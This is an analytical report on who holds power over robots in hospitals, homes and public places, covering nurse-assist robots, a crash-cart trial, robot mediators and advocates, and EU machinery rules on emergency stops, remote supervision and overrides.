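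Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Robot, Uninterrupted* that emergency department staff are interrupted as often as once every six minutes, which increases the risk of errors. A robot that asks someone to unload it adds another interruption, and some people can ignore it more easily than others. A surgeon can usually walk past a robot with a full drawer, but a nurse has to stop if a patient needs what is in it.

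MultiCare, a health system in Tacoma, Washington, introduced Moxi robots in 2023 and had suspended the programme by 2025. According to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, nurses said the robots were "annoying" and "got in the way", and administrators said they didn't make financial sense. Because both groups had reasons to end the programme, the case doesn't show whether the nurses' complaints alone would have been enough. A hospital where the robots saved money but the nurses disliked them would be a better test of the nurses' power.

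Hospitals pay a recurring fee for Moxi, according to Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*. This probably makes the robots easier to return than if the hospitals had bought them, but the hospitals hold the contracts, not the nurses. Hospitals also don't control who owns Diligent, the company that makes Moxi. Serve Robotics, which makes food delivery robots, bought Diligent for $29 million and expects each hospital to bring in $200,000 to $400,000 a year.

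Diligent employs clinicians to advise on the robot. One of them, a former intensive care nurse, agrees that nurses should have a say in how robots affect their profession. In the Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals*, he said his team was "representing the voice of the medical profession". He may well understand what nurses need, but he works for Diligent, and the nurses on a ward can't replace him if they think he represents them badly.

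### Robots in surgery and on a labour ward

Surgical robots can change who has control even if nobody designed them to. The surgeon operates the robot from a distance instead of standing over the patient. *Coordinating Clinical Teams* (Taylor, Lee and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which this separation changed how the team communicated and gave the other members more autonomy. In one, Pelikan and colleagues found that surgical robots shifted power from the surgeon to the rest of the team by redistributing roles and tasks.

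This is a gain in "power to" more than "power over". A nurse who stands beside the patient while the surgeon sits at the controls may have to make more decisions about instruments and equipment, but the surgeon still directs the operation. Arranging the instruments as she thinks best may not make the nurse more willing to say that the surgeon is making a mistake. She may also be held responsible for more if something goes wrong.

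A robot can also affect control by giving advice. The robot that recommended bed and nurse assignments on a Boston labour ward used "learning from demonstration", which Robohub's *MIT robot helps nurses schedule tasks on labor floor* describes as training a system by having it observe people do the task. *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* reports that nurses and physicians accepted the robot's high-quality recommendations 90 percent of the time in the experiment before its trial on the ward.

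Participants made errors at about the same rate whether the advice came from a robot or a computer, and when the quality of the advice changed during the experiment, they adjusted better if it came from the robot. These results were contrary to the researchers' concern that a robot's physical presence might make people trust it too much. Unlike people following a robot through a smoky hallway, these participants knew the work well enough to judge the advice.

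The 90 percent figure does not measure obedience, because an experienced nurse would often have made the same choice without the robot. It is also little evidence of who would control the schedule after a year of use. If the resource nurse's manager began asking her to explain each rejection, she might accept doubtful recommendations to avoid having to explain herself. The manager would then have gained control over her work without changing the robot.

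### Stopping the line

Taylor and Lee study a robot meant to change the balance of power. To "stop the line" is to halt unsafe behaviour before it causes harm. The phrase comes from factories where any worker who sees a fault may stop the assembly line. In a hospital, a nurse might stop the line by telling a physician he has skipped a safety check.

Nurses are well placed to do this because they spend so much time with patients. The paper cites an estimate of 400,000 preventable deaths a year in American hospitals, 70 percent of them due to failures of communication and collaboration, though such estimates vary widely. Nurses who challenge higher-ranking clinicians, who generally have more education, often face confrontation or penalties, which discourages them from speaking up again.

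Hospitals have tried to solve this with checklists and team training. Checklists should help a nurse because she can point to a rule instead of relying on her own standing. Checklists and training have both made patients safer, but many teams don't adopt them, and people at the top of the hierarchy have been especially critical of them. A nurse may then have to challenge a physician about the checklist as well.

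For three months, Taylor and colleagues worked with nurses from five US hospitals on how a robot might help. Their specialities included paediatrics, critical care and anaesthesia. In interviews, the nurses described their experiences of teamwork and imagined uses for a system that would detect groups of people, follow their movements and interact with them.

The nurses wanted the robot to act as a neutral third party. It could object when a physician ignored a safety protocol, or tell the physician when someone contaminated the sterile field (the area kept free of germs), so the nurse wouldn't have to. They also imagined a robotic version of the crash cart, the trolley that holds emergency drugs and equipment. It would drive to the bedside, open the right drawers and guide the team through a resuscitation.

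This might help because the robot would be immune to what French and Raven call coercive power. The physician can humiliate a nurse or complain to her manager, but neither threat would work on the robot. The nurse, though, would be safe only if the physician didn't blame her for the warning. If she had to press a button to trigger it, everyone in a small team might guess who had pressed it. A robot that detected errors by itself would protect her better, but it would need to watch the whole team and rarely be wrong.

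The physician could also ignore the robot, as some ignore checklists. Taylor and colleagues hope that the "cool factor" of robots will help with adoption, but novelty wears off. A hospital rule that everyone must pause when the robot gives a warning would give the robot legitimate power, and would probably matter more than the robot's appearance. Even then, the robot could enforce only what somebody had written into a protocol, so a nurse who thinks a patient looks worse than he did an hour ago would still have to raise the concern herself.

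All of this describes what nurses wanted. No robot interrupted a physician in the study, and the participants were nurses, so the study can't show how physicians would react.

### A crash cart on trial

Some of the same researchers later built the cart. *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart!* (Taylor, Tanjim and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions. The first was a discarded tool cart mounted on the motorised base of a hoverboard. Two emergency medicine educators watched videos of it and said it should look like a real crash cart and recommend supplies. The second version therefore had six drawers that an operator could open remotely. The third did not drive around, and used lights, speech and alerts to point out supplies and remind people of tasks.

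The researchers tried only the second version with clinical teams treating simulated patients. A hidden researcher drove the cart and opened its drawers during 30-minute emergency exercises at a two-day training event. Four teams used the robot and nine used an ordinary cart, with six to eight people in each team.

Teams with the robot reported an average workload of 56.8 out of 100, compared with 64.0 for the others (p = 0.04). The researchers conclude that the robot may have reduced the workload. But they compared individuals' ratings as if each person had been through a separate emergency, when people on the same team had shared one. Ignoring this makes the averages look more precise than they are, by a factor of roughly:

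√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of people in a team and r is the correlation between teammates' ratings. With six people and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is about 1.22. The test statistic would then fall from 2.08 to about 1.7 and no longer be significant at the 5 percent level. With only four robot teams, one easy exercise or well-organised group could also explain much of the difference.

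The other results make a reduction in workload harder to believe. The robot scored 39.4 out of 100 for usability, in the range the researchers call "not acceptable", and many participants thought they would need technical help to use it. Drawers opened to show people where to find things, but most people overlooked them and kept searching one drawer after another.

The cart also got in the way. Its hardware prevented people from pushing it by hand, so they had to walk around it in a tight space. Its sudden movements startled some of them during critical tasks. One participant yelled at the cart when it moved while they were trying to take something out of it.

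Anyone on the team can push an ordinary crash cart wherever they want, but an operator the team couldn't see controlled the robot. Shouting was one of the few ways left to object. Taylor and colleagues conclude that staff must be able to override the robot, for example by stopping it. The robot was meant to give nurses more power, so it seems they should at least be able to move it out of the way.

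The third version should avoid some of these problems, but nobody used it during an exercise. The researchers only demonstrated it to four clinicians and asked for comments. Two liked the idea of a metronome sound to set the rhythm of chest compressions, and some wanted the cart to say the full names of medications.

None of the carts challenged a physician, so the idea of a robot that stops the line remains untested. The lessons from the trial count against it to some extent. The 2025 paper recommends that the robot assist only when prompted, whereas the nurses in 2019 wanted one that would speak up when nobody else dared to. But the 2025 paper also suggests that the cart could speak when it detects a risk to a patient. The two suggestions are compatible if the cart normally waits for a request but may give an unprompted warning about a serious error, although a false alarm during a resuscitation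 would still be harmful.

A simulation could test this directly. An actor playing the physician would skip the same safety step with every team, and the robotic cart would give a warning in half of the exercises. Researchers could measure how often the error went uncorrected and whether the nurse supported the warning. Physicians would need to be the participants in other exercises, because an actor's reaction is scripted. Researchers could also check whether nurses who had worked with the cart spoke up less when it was absent because they had got used to leaving objections to it.

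### A robot guard in public

Hospital staff can complain to a manager about a robot, but people who meet one in a public place may not know who owns it. Agrawal and Williams's field study of a robot security guard is therefore a useful comparison. In it, people who saw the guard as more humanlike complied more often.

A human guard usually has legitimate power from the building's owner and some coercive power, because he can call colleagues or the police. A robot guard has the same backing only if people believe somebody will come if it calls. The study shows that such a robot can influence people outside the laboratory. But following a machine's instruction in a corridor is often only a minor inconvenience, so the study is weaker evidence of what people would do if the robot told them to give up something they needed.

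The risk of ignoring a robot guard also depends on who is passing. An office worker with a badge can do so fairly safely, but someone who is sheltering in a doorway or doesn't understand the language the robot speaks has more reason to fear the consequences. An average compliance rate would hide this difference. Field studies of robot guards would be more informative if they recorded what people expected to happen if they refused.

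### Robots as mentors to autistic people

Researchers often give robots authority over people who had no part in the robots' design. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, reviewed 142 HRI papers about autism published between 2016 and 2022. Nearly 90 percent did not include autistic people in the design of the research or the robot. In 17.7 percent, researchers consulted only therapists, caretakers or special educators.

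Most of these robots were for diagnosis or treatment, including training in social skills such as eye contact. The more humanlike robots were more likely to be mentors, and the less humanlike ones peers. A mentor has legitimate power because it is in charge of the lesson, and expert power because it supposedly knows the correct behaviour. Rizvi objects that this makes a machine the model of human conduct and treats an autistic person's way of communicating as a fault.

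The objection draws on what the sociologist Damian Milton called the double empathy problem. When an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the failure is on both sides, yet social skills training usually aims to change only the autistic person. Rizvi recommends robots that would teach non-autistic people, whose habits usually set the standard, how to communicate with autistic people.

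The link between a humanlike appearance and a mentor's role also has a more ordinary explanation. Researchers who want to teach eye contact need a robot with eyes, so they may choose its appearance to suit the lesson. That wouldn't make a humanlike robot a good choice. Rizvi cites evidence that autistic children prefer robots that don't look human, but only 13.9 percent of the studies used such robots.

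Rizvi also notes that some autistic adults want to develop their social skills, so a robot mentor isn't always an imposition. An adult who chooses what to practise and can end the session has far more power over the robot than a child whose therapist has chosen the robot, the skill and the standard for success. The review tallies study designs, so it can't show how the autistic participants felt about their robot mentors, but its figures suggest that researchers rarely gave them a chance to object before the lesson began.

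### When carers and the people they care for disagree

The nurses who wanted to stop the line and the caregivers who imagined a robot persuading someone to take unwanted medication both asked for a neutral third party. The nurses wanted help against people who outranked them, while the caregivers wanted it against someone who depended on them. Somebody has to decide which of the two people the robot should try to change, so being a machine doesn't by itself make it neutral.

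A caregiver may have good reasons for wanting a robot to help with medication. Arguing about tablets every morning can damage a relationship, and the patient may have forgotten why they need them. But the patient may also be refusing because of side effects that nobody has taken seriously. A robot that only repeats the doctor's instruction adds to the pressure on the patient without passing on what they say. It could serve both people better by asking why the patient doesn't want the medicine and, if they agree, sending the answer to the doctor.

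The evidence here comes mostly from asking people what they want, and caregivers are easier to ask than people with dementia. Who chose the goal also matters, because someone who asks a robot to nag them about exercise has accepted its pressure in advance, while someone whose relative switched it on may not have. Field studies would need to record refusals and what the caregiver did next, because a person who takes their tablets more often may have been persuaded by the robot or just worn down by it.

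### A robot advocate for disabled students

Markelius, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Whether and How Social Robots Can Support Mediation*, interviewed two disabled students and two disability practitioners at the University of Cambridge, then held two focus groups with five and four disabled students. Participants saw a video of social robots, and the second focus group also watched a short demonstration.

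Disabled students in Britain have a legal right to reasonable adjustments, such as extra time in exams, but getting them can take a lot of work. One student was supposed to have recordings of lectures, but the department didn't provide them despite repeated requests, and the student no longer expected to get them before leaving. A practitioner suggested that a robot could email these requests so that students wouldn't have to keep explaining their situation.

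This would save the student time, but the department had already ignored a person and might ignore a robot just as easily. The student had no way to make the department face consequences for failing to act. A robot could help if it recorded the missed deadline and automatically referred the case to someone with authority over the department, though most of its power would then come from the complaints procedure.

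Participants liked the idea of a listener that wouldn't judge them, but were less sure that it would understand them. One worried that a robot trained on non-autistic people would misread autistic people's body language. Participants also wanted to keep control of their own voice. An advocate that makes a student's request sound more polite but leaves out what the student meant to say takes some power from the student.

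The most serious worry was that the university would fund and provide the robot. Students might tell it about their health or past, then find that their interests conflicted with the university's. Cambridge's human disability mentors also work for the university, but they have very limited contact with other parts of it and act as "quasi-independent" allies. This suggests that an institution can pay for an advocate without controlling everything the advocate does. A robot would need similar separation from the rest of the university, and students would need a way to verify this.

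Nobody in the study used a robot to ask for an adjustment. The study describes in detail what a few people at one university thought might help, which is enough to identify problems with the idea but not to show that it works.

### Mediating between unequal people

A mediator, unlike an advocate, is supposed to help a whole group rather than one person. In *What Could a Social Mediator Robot Do?*, Weisswange, Javed and colleagues (2023) analysed 25 videos of people in groups, some from films and some from real life, to find possible roles for a robot mediator. One of the six roles they identified was balancing power. The others included leading discussions, resolving conflicts and drawing in people who had been left out.

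To reduce the effects of rank, the human mediators in the videos arranged the seats so that rank was less obvious or started with a light-hearted game. Weisswange and colleagues suggest that a mediator could also state a junior member's opinion on their behalf, or point out domineering behaviour without causing as much resentment as a colleague would. They didn't test any of these methods with a robot.

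The paper summarises earlier experiments showing that robots can affect how groups behave. One robot made a conversation more balanced by addressing the least dominant person. Another used its gaze to encourage quieter people to participate. When an actor insulted a teammate and a robot intervened, people became more aware that the actor had broken a social norm. A bullied nurse may want this, although it could also make the conflict worse.

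People can have equal speaking time without having equal power. A junior doctor might talk for half of a meeting and still lose every decision to a consultant who speaks for two minutes. Speaking time is easy to measure, but researchers would have to look at whose proposals the group adopted to find out whether the balance of power had changed. They would also need to study groups with a real hierarchy, because strangers in a laboratory can disagree without worrying about consequences at work.

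A mediator that openly helps the weaker person may also lose the stronger person's cooperation. Weisswange and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's attempts to include an outsider didn't always work, apparently because people saw it as favouring one side. A robot might avoid this by asking everyone for an opinion before the senior person speaks. This treats everyone the same way, but still helps those who would otherwise have waited to hear the senior person's view.

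The person who sets up the robot also decides what counts as success. In another study cited by Weisswange and colleagues, a robot guided people through a collaborative game. When its goal was to improve their performance, they scored better, and when its goal was to balance participation, the group became more cohesive. A manager who could choose only one setting might well choose performance.

### Support or surveillance?

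To help the weaker person, a robot usually has to collect information about what people do, and management can use much of that information to monitor the same person. The table lists possible uses, not documented cases.

| How a robot could help | What it would need to record | How management could use the record |
|---|---|---|
| Warn a physician who skips a safety step | What each team member did and when | To discipline a nurse for her own mistakes |
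| Help staff remember what they did in an emergency | Which drawers they opened and when | To compare how fast they work |
| Encourage quieter people to speak in meetings | How long and how often each person spoke | To rate employees on participation |
| Chase up a disabled student's adjustments | The student's needs and complaints | To identify students who complain often |

Parts of such a system already exist or are under discussion. A TUG at a Missouri hospital opens its compartments only for someone with a unique ID and the right fingerprint, according to the Catholic Health Association. This protects the medicines, but a lock that can identify a user could also log each opening. In the crash cart paper, Taylor and colleagues propose that the cart track which supplies people take, to help staff with their records and show roughly when they carried out each task. This would help the nurse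 who has to write everything down during a resuscitation, but it would also let her manager see how long she took to find the adrenaline.

Supporters of these robots can reply that hospitals already monitor nurses, often through records that leave out what physicians did. A robot that records everyone might therefore protect a nurse, for example by showing that a physician ignored her warning before a patient died. The student with the missing lecture recordings could likewise use a log of every request and refusal as evidence against someone more powerful.

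A robot's recording helps the weaker person only if that person can get it. A nurse who has to ask the hospital for the recording may find that the hospital withholds it to defend itself. But the hospital can search the recording for her mistakes without asking her. The academics in the Cambridge workshops who would have avoided an employer's wellbeing robot made a similar judgement about who would control the data.

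No study described here shows a robot giving a nurse, a student or a patient lasting power over someone who outranks them, and none shows managers using a robot to punish them. Both the case for support and the objection to it therefore rest mostly on predictions. The objection's prediction requires fewer people to cooperate, because a hospital can start using a robot's records to monitor nurses without any change in how physicians behave, while a robot that speaks for nurses works only if physicians listen to it.

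Some designs would reduce the risk. A cart could warn the team about a break in the sterile field and then immediately delete the video, which is no longer needed. It could keep a record of an emergency only if the staff involved could read it and use it in a dispute. To find out whether such a robot helped nurses, a hospital could ask them anonymously after six months whether they would keep it, and let them send it back if they said no.

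## Rules and technical controls over who can stop or override a robot

Machinery law covers how a robot must stop in much more detail than who may stop it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will become the main law in Europe when it replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine. Robots put on the market under the old directive can stay on sale, so a hospital could have delivery robots built under both laws.

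Manufacturers also follow technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The best-known standard for robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), is for industrial robots. It excludes healthcare robots, service robots and consumer products, so it doesn't cover a hospital's delivery robot or a humanoid that does housework. However, ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the standard's safety principles can be used for other robots.

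Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, from 2014. In June 2026 the revised edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval. The draft isn't intended for medical applications. Carrying clean linen presumably isn't one, but carrying medicines might be, so a robot that carries them could fall outside both standards.

Six kinds of control affect who can stop or direct a robot. The table gives a typical arrangement, though few robots have all six.

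| Control | Who can use it | Who can remove or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Anyone who can reach it | The manufacturer, if it wouldn't reduce the risk |
| Protective stop | Anyone the robot's sensors detect | An operator with access to a special mode |
| Enabling device | The person holding it | Whoever selects the operating mode |
| User account | People an administrator has added | The administrator, and sometimes the software supplier |
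| Remote operation | A supervisor or remote driver | The manufacturer, or an owner who can refuse the connection |
| Software update | Usually the manufacturer or software supplier | The owner, if the contract allows it |

### Buttons, sensors and switches

An emergency stop is usually a red button. Under the Machinery Regulation, it must be easy to see, quick to reach and available in every operating mode. Once someone presses it, the machine stays stopped until the button is released. Releasing it allows a restart but doesn't start the machine. The requirement doesn't limit the button to staff, so both patients and physicians can use it. A manufacturer can leave it out if it wouldn't reduce the risk, for instance because it wouldn't stop the machine any sooner.

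A less obvious exception covers robots that drive around. The regulation's section on stopping, which includes the emergency stop, "does not apply to the travelling function" of mobile machines. A delivery robot with an arm would normally need an emergency stop for the arm, but this section doesn't require one for its wheels. To make an autonomous robot's travel safe, the manufacturer must have it work in an enclosed zone, fit sensors that detect people, animals and obstacles, or do both. The manufacturer may well add a stop button after assessing the risks, but someone who wants to stop a delivery robot in a corridor can rely more on standing in front of it than on finding a button.

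A robot's safety system triggers a protective stop by itself, such as when a sensor detects a person or someone opens a gate, so people can cause one without meaning to. Technicians sometimes need to work with such a sensor switched off, for example to clear a jam, and the regulation allows a special mode for this. That mode must lock out all the others, and it must let dangerous parts move only while the technician holds a control and only in conditions that reduce the risk. It must also prevent anyone from starting a dangerous movement by setting off a sensor. If the manufacturer can't meet all these conditions at once, it must make the area safe in another way.

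The technician's handheld control is often an enabling device, a switch that normally has three positions. The robot can move only while she keeps the switch in the middle position, and it stops if she lets go or squeezes hard in a panic. The device doesn't usually start movement on its own, but it lets the person closest to the danger prevent or stop movements that she or somebody else commands. According to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the 2025 industrial standard covers enabling functions as well as emergency, protective and normal stops.

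### Accounts, remote control and updates

User accounts restrict who can change how a robot works. The Machinery Regulation requires a lockable selector on machines whose operating modes need different safety measures, but manufacturers can instead use another method that restricts some functions to certain categories of operator. A hospital might let nurses choose a robot's destination but allow only technicians to enter the mode for clearing jams. The regulation doesn't specify which employees belong in which category, so the administrator who sets up the accounts has a good deal of power over the robot without operating it.

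A software supplier can have more power than the administrator. Intrinsic's *Robot Operating Terms of Service* require customers to let their equipment contact the company's servers at least once a month, so that Intrinsic can check the software version and the customer's compliance with the terms. If a robot misses a check-in, Intrinsic's services on that equipment may stop working, or Intrinsic may suspend them. A factory that owns a robot could therefore lose the software that runs it.

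For robots that travel by themselves, the Machinery Regulation distinguishes supervisors from drivers. A supervisor watches the robot from a distance, though not necessarily all the time, and can only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position. A driver is responsible for its movement and may steer it by remote control. Aethon's technicians in Pittsburgh do something like supervision when they check on a TUG, and they act as drivers when they steer it by hand. (European law doesn't apply to TUGs in American hospitals, but the comparison shows how quickly one person can move between the roles.)

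A robot must perform its safety functions even when a supervisor's order conflicts with them. If she tells it to start while a child is standing in front of it, it must stay where it is. This is close to a legal requirement for robots to refuse orders, although a simple sensor can be enough to meet it, and the robot doesn't need to understand the command.

The supervisor can also act only when she can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and when the robot's protective devices are working. Read literally, this condition also applies to stopping the robot. That can hardly be the intention, since a supervisor whose camera has failed has a good reason to stop it. Another provision helps by requiring that the robot be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, but the function might not count as inactive when the camera picture is frozen. The Commission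 could remove the doubt by exempting stopping from the condition.

A remote-controlled robot must stop automatically if its driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if it receives no validation signal within a set time. It must respond only to the control units intended for it. These rules protect people from a runaway robot, though a robot that stops because the network has failed may block a doorway.

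When a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for their stop controls. According to IDEC, which sells safety equipment, the second part of the 2025 industrial standard has new sections on cybersecurity and on local control, remote control and a "single point-of-control". A single point of control is meant to prevent anyone from starting a robot from the office while a technician is working beside it.

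Following the industrial standard may not be enough to satisfy the new Machinery Regulation. The Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), has a table that matches the standard's clauses to legal requirements. The table's heading on power failures doesn't mention the loss of a network connection, which the Regulation includes under the same number. The table therefore seems to follow the outgoing directive, and a manufacturer would need to check separately what its robot does when the connection fails.

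The regulation requires a machine to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence whenever someone changes its software, with or without permission. It must be able to keep a log of interventions and of new safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Machines designed to change their own behaviour must also record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. Neither an operator nor the machine's own learning may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard.

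These logs are kept "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine complies with the regulation. A nurse who suspected that an update had made a robot less cautious couldn't use this requirement to demand the log. The restriction should also make it harder for a manager to justify using the log to discipline her, though it doesn't prevent the hospital from keeping other records. These provisions also don't give the hospital a right to decline an update. That depends on its contract, and under terms like Intrinsic's, a customer who kept a robot offline to avoid changes could lose use of the software.

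Industry has tried to delay some of these requirements. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked to postpone the cybersecurity provisions. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, industry wanted the rules on tampering and on the five-year log to start on 11 December 2027, and those on AI to be delayed by at least 24 months. The European Union amended the regulation in July 2026 but did not change the starting date. In August, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave that date as 20 January 2027.

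The July amendment may eventually have more effect on who can override a robot. It obliges the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act, which EUROGIP describes as covering matters such as human monitoring and risk management. A general duty to allow human oversight would still not specify whether the human is the nurse beside the robot or someone at the manufacturer's office.

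### A home robot with a remote operator

NEO is a humanoid home robot made by 1X. It does some chores by itself. For chores it hasn't learned, 1X's *NEO* describes a mode in which one of the company's "Experts" supervises the robot remotely at scheduled times. These operators wear virtual-reality headsets and control the robot's movements, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that teleoperators would do much of the work at first, according to DroneXL (2025).

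It is unclear how many people live with the robot. OODA Loop reports that it should launch by the end of 2026, while Contrary Research's *1X* describes the first consumer deployments as already under way. The division of control is therefore known mostly from the company's announcements, and few owners have had time to test it.

The owner nominally has most of the control over NEO. She can give it orders by voice, plan its chores in an app and pilot it remotely herself. She chooses when an operator may work and which difficult tasks the operator may do. She can also keep the robot out of certain rooms and have it blur people's faces. AiNews reports that she must approve the connection each time an operator connects, even for a session she has already scheduled.

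The operator can direct the robot's body during a session but is supposed to stay within those limits. 1X has also set limits that apply to both the owner and the operator. NEO doesn't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, so an owner who wants a hot pan moved can't get around this by booking an operator. Operators are employees, and they may decline a task that the robot could physically do, such as searching a flatmate's drawers. Whether they could refuse without getting into trouble would depend on 1X's rules for its staff.

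An owner who refuses every session keeps strangers out of her home, but her NEO, which cost about $20,000, may do fewer chores. Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, in which NEO works better the more data its owner is willing to share. In French and Raven's terms, this gives 1X some reward power.

How much an owner's consent protects her depends on how 1X enforces it. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a Reddit user who worried that police with a warrant might order an operator to look through an absent owner's wallet. This scenario is speculative. If the robot itself rejects every connection the owner hasn't approved, an operator can't take over without her approval. If consent is only a rule for 1X's staff, the company could waive it or a court might order it to. Even a technical block would protect her only as long as no software update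 removed it.

A guest has less control than the owner or the remote operator. He hasn't agreed to anything, and he may not realise that a person in a headset is controlling the robot that clears his plate. Blurring his face would partly hide his identity, but not what he says at dinner. He can ask the owner to end the session, so his protection depends on her goodwill.

European machinery law might not help him much if NEO came to Europe. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under certain other electrical or radio laws, and it is unclear whether a humanoid that folds laundry is a household appliance. If the regulation did apply, an operator who folded shirts through the robot would be doing far more than a supervisor is allowed to, so 1X would have to treat the session as remote control and provide the automatic stops required for it.

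### Officials and driverless vehicles

Driverless taxis raise the same question on public roads, where the person with the most authority may be a firefighter who has no account with the company. The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles, so its limits on supervisors don't apply. Road-vehicle law applies instead, including state rules in places such as California.

An emergency official may want a driverless taxi to stop, leave a street or stay out of an area. She can probably stop one by standing in front of it. Getting it to move is harder because she has to reach someone who can direct it, normally at the company. Her authority over the vehicle is then of little use unless the company has a duty to answer, check that she is an official and act in time.

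To keep a whole fleet away from a fire, the official would need to send the company a boundary instead of dealing with each car. The company may also need to be able to decline, for instance if the quickest way out would take a passenger through smoke. But if it could decline whenever it preferred its own judgement, the official could do little more than make suggestions. A workable rule would allow refusals only in cases of immediate danger and require the company to give its reason while she is still on the line.

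### A visitor, a nurse and a remote supervisor

Suppose a new delivery robot is carrying medicine down a narrow corridor in a European hospital in 2027. A visitor pushing his father's wheelchair wants it to stop so they can pass. The nurse waiting for the medicine wants it to keep going. A remote supervisor, alerted to a problem with one of its wheels, wants to move the robot to a side room.

| Person | Can order | Can stop | Can decline |
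|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Nothing | The robot, by standing in its way or pressing a button if it has one | The robot's request to move aside, unless hospital rules require it |
| Nurse | Whatever deliveries her account allows | The robot, in the same ways as the visitor | To send the robot or unload it, subject to her duties at work |
| Remote supervisor | A start, or a move to a safe position | The robot, from a distance | To restart it while she thinks it is unsafe |

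When the visitor steps in front of the robot, its sensors should detect him and make it stop, even if no one has given him permission. Neither the nurse nor the supervisor can make the robot drive into him, because its safety functions have to keep working whatever they order. If he presses an emergency stop, the supervisor can't cancel it from her desk by switching modes, because the emergency stop overrides every mode.

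The rules are less helpful once the robot has stopped. The visitor can keep it there but can't send it backwards, and the regulation doesn't cover when he should give way. If he moves, the robot may be able to restart by itself, as long as this isn't hazardous. If he has pressed a button, somebody has to release it. The regulation requires "an appropriate operation" to do this but doesn't limit it to staff, so the visitor could release the button himself without knowing about the wheel.

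The nurse and the supervisor still disagree. If the wheel is dangerous, the supervisor should keep the robot out of use, and the nurse can collect the medicine on foot. If the wheel is only noisy, the delivery probably matters more. The regulation lets the supervisor move the robot to a safe position but doesn't rank her decision above the nurse's request. The requirement that one control position block the others doesn't determine which position should take priority. The manufacturer may have settled this in the software without asking the hospital.

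The rules therefore settle the visitor's conflict with the robot but not the conflict between the nurse and the supervisor. Machinery law mainly concerns injuries that machines cause, and a general law about whose errand is more urgent would be hard to write. Under the override table that Slavkovik and colleagues propose, the outcome would depend on the robot's reason for refusing, but here the robot has no objection of its own. The hospital needs a rule for such cases. A sensible one would let the supervisor halt the robot for a suspected fault, but require her to contact the ward before taking it away with a patient's medicine inside.

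### How people use the controls

The new "normal stop" in the 2025 industrial standard is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop, according to IBF Solutions. This suggests that some workers had been using the emergency stop for ordinary pauses, perhaps because it was the nearest button. A worker who sees colleagues press it several times a day may react more slowly in a real emergency.

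Access rights can fail in similarly ordinary ways. A nurse who has forgotten her badge may borrow a colleague's, and the robot's log will then record the wrong person. A remote supervisor who is watching thirty robots may miss an alert even though she can see each one's working area. Neither the regulation nor a user manual can show how often such failures happen, or whether a cleaner on a temporary contract would dare to stop an expensive robot carrying something for a surgeon, even with the button in easy reach.

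A hospital could test who can stop a robot in practice by running an unannounced drill on the night shift. Staff running the drill would ask the nearest person to stop the robot, then record how long that person took, whether they tried to get permission first, and who restarted the robot.
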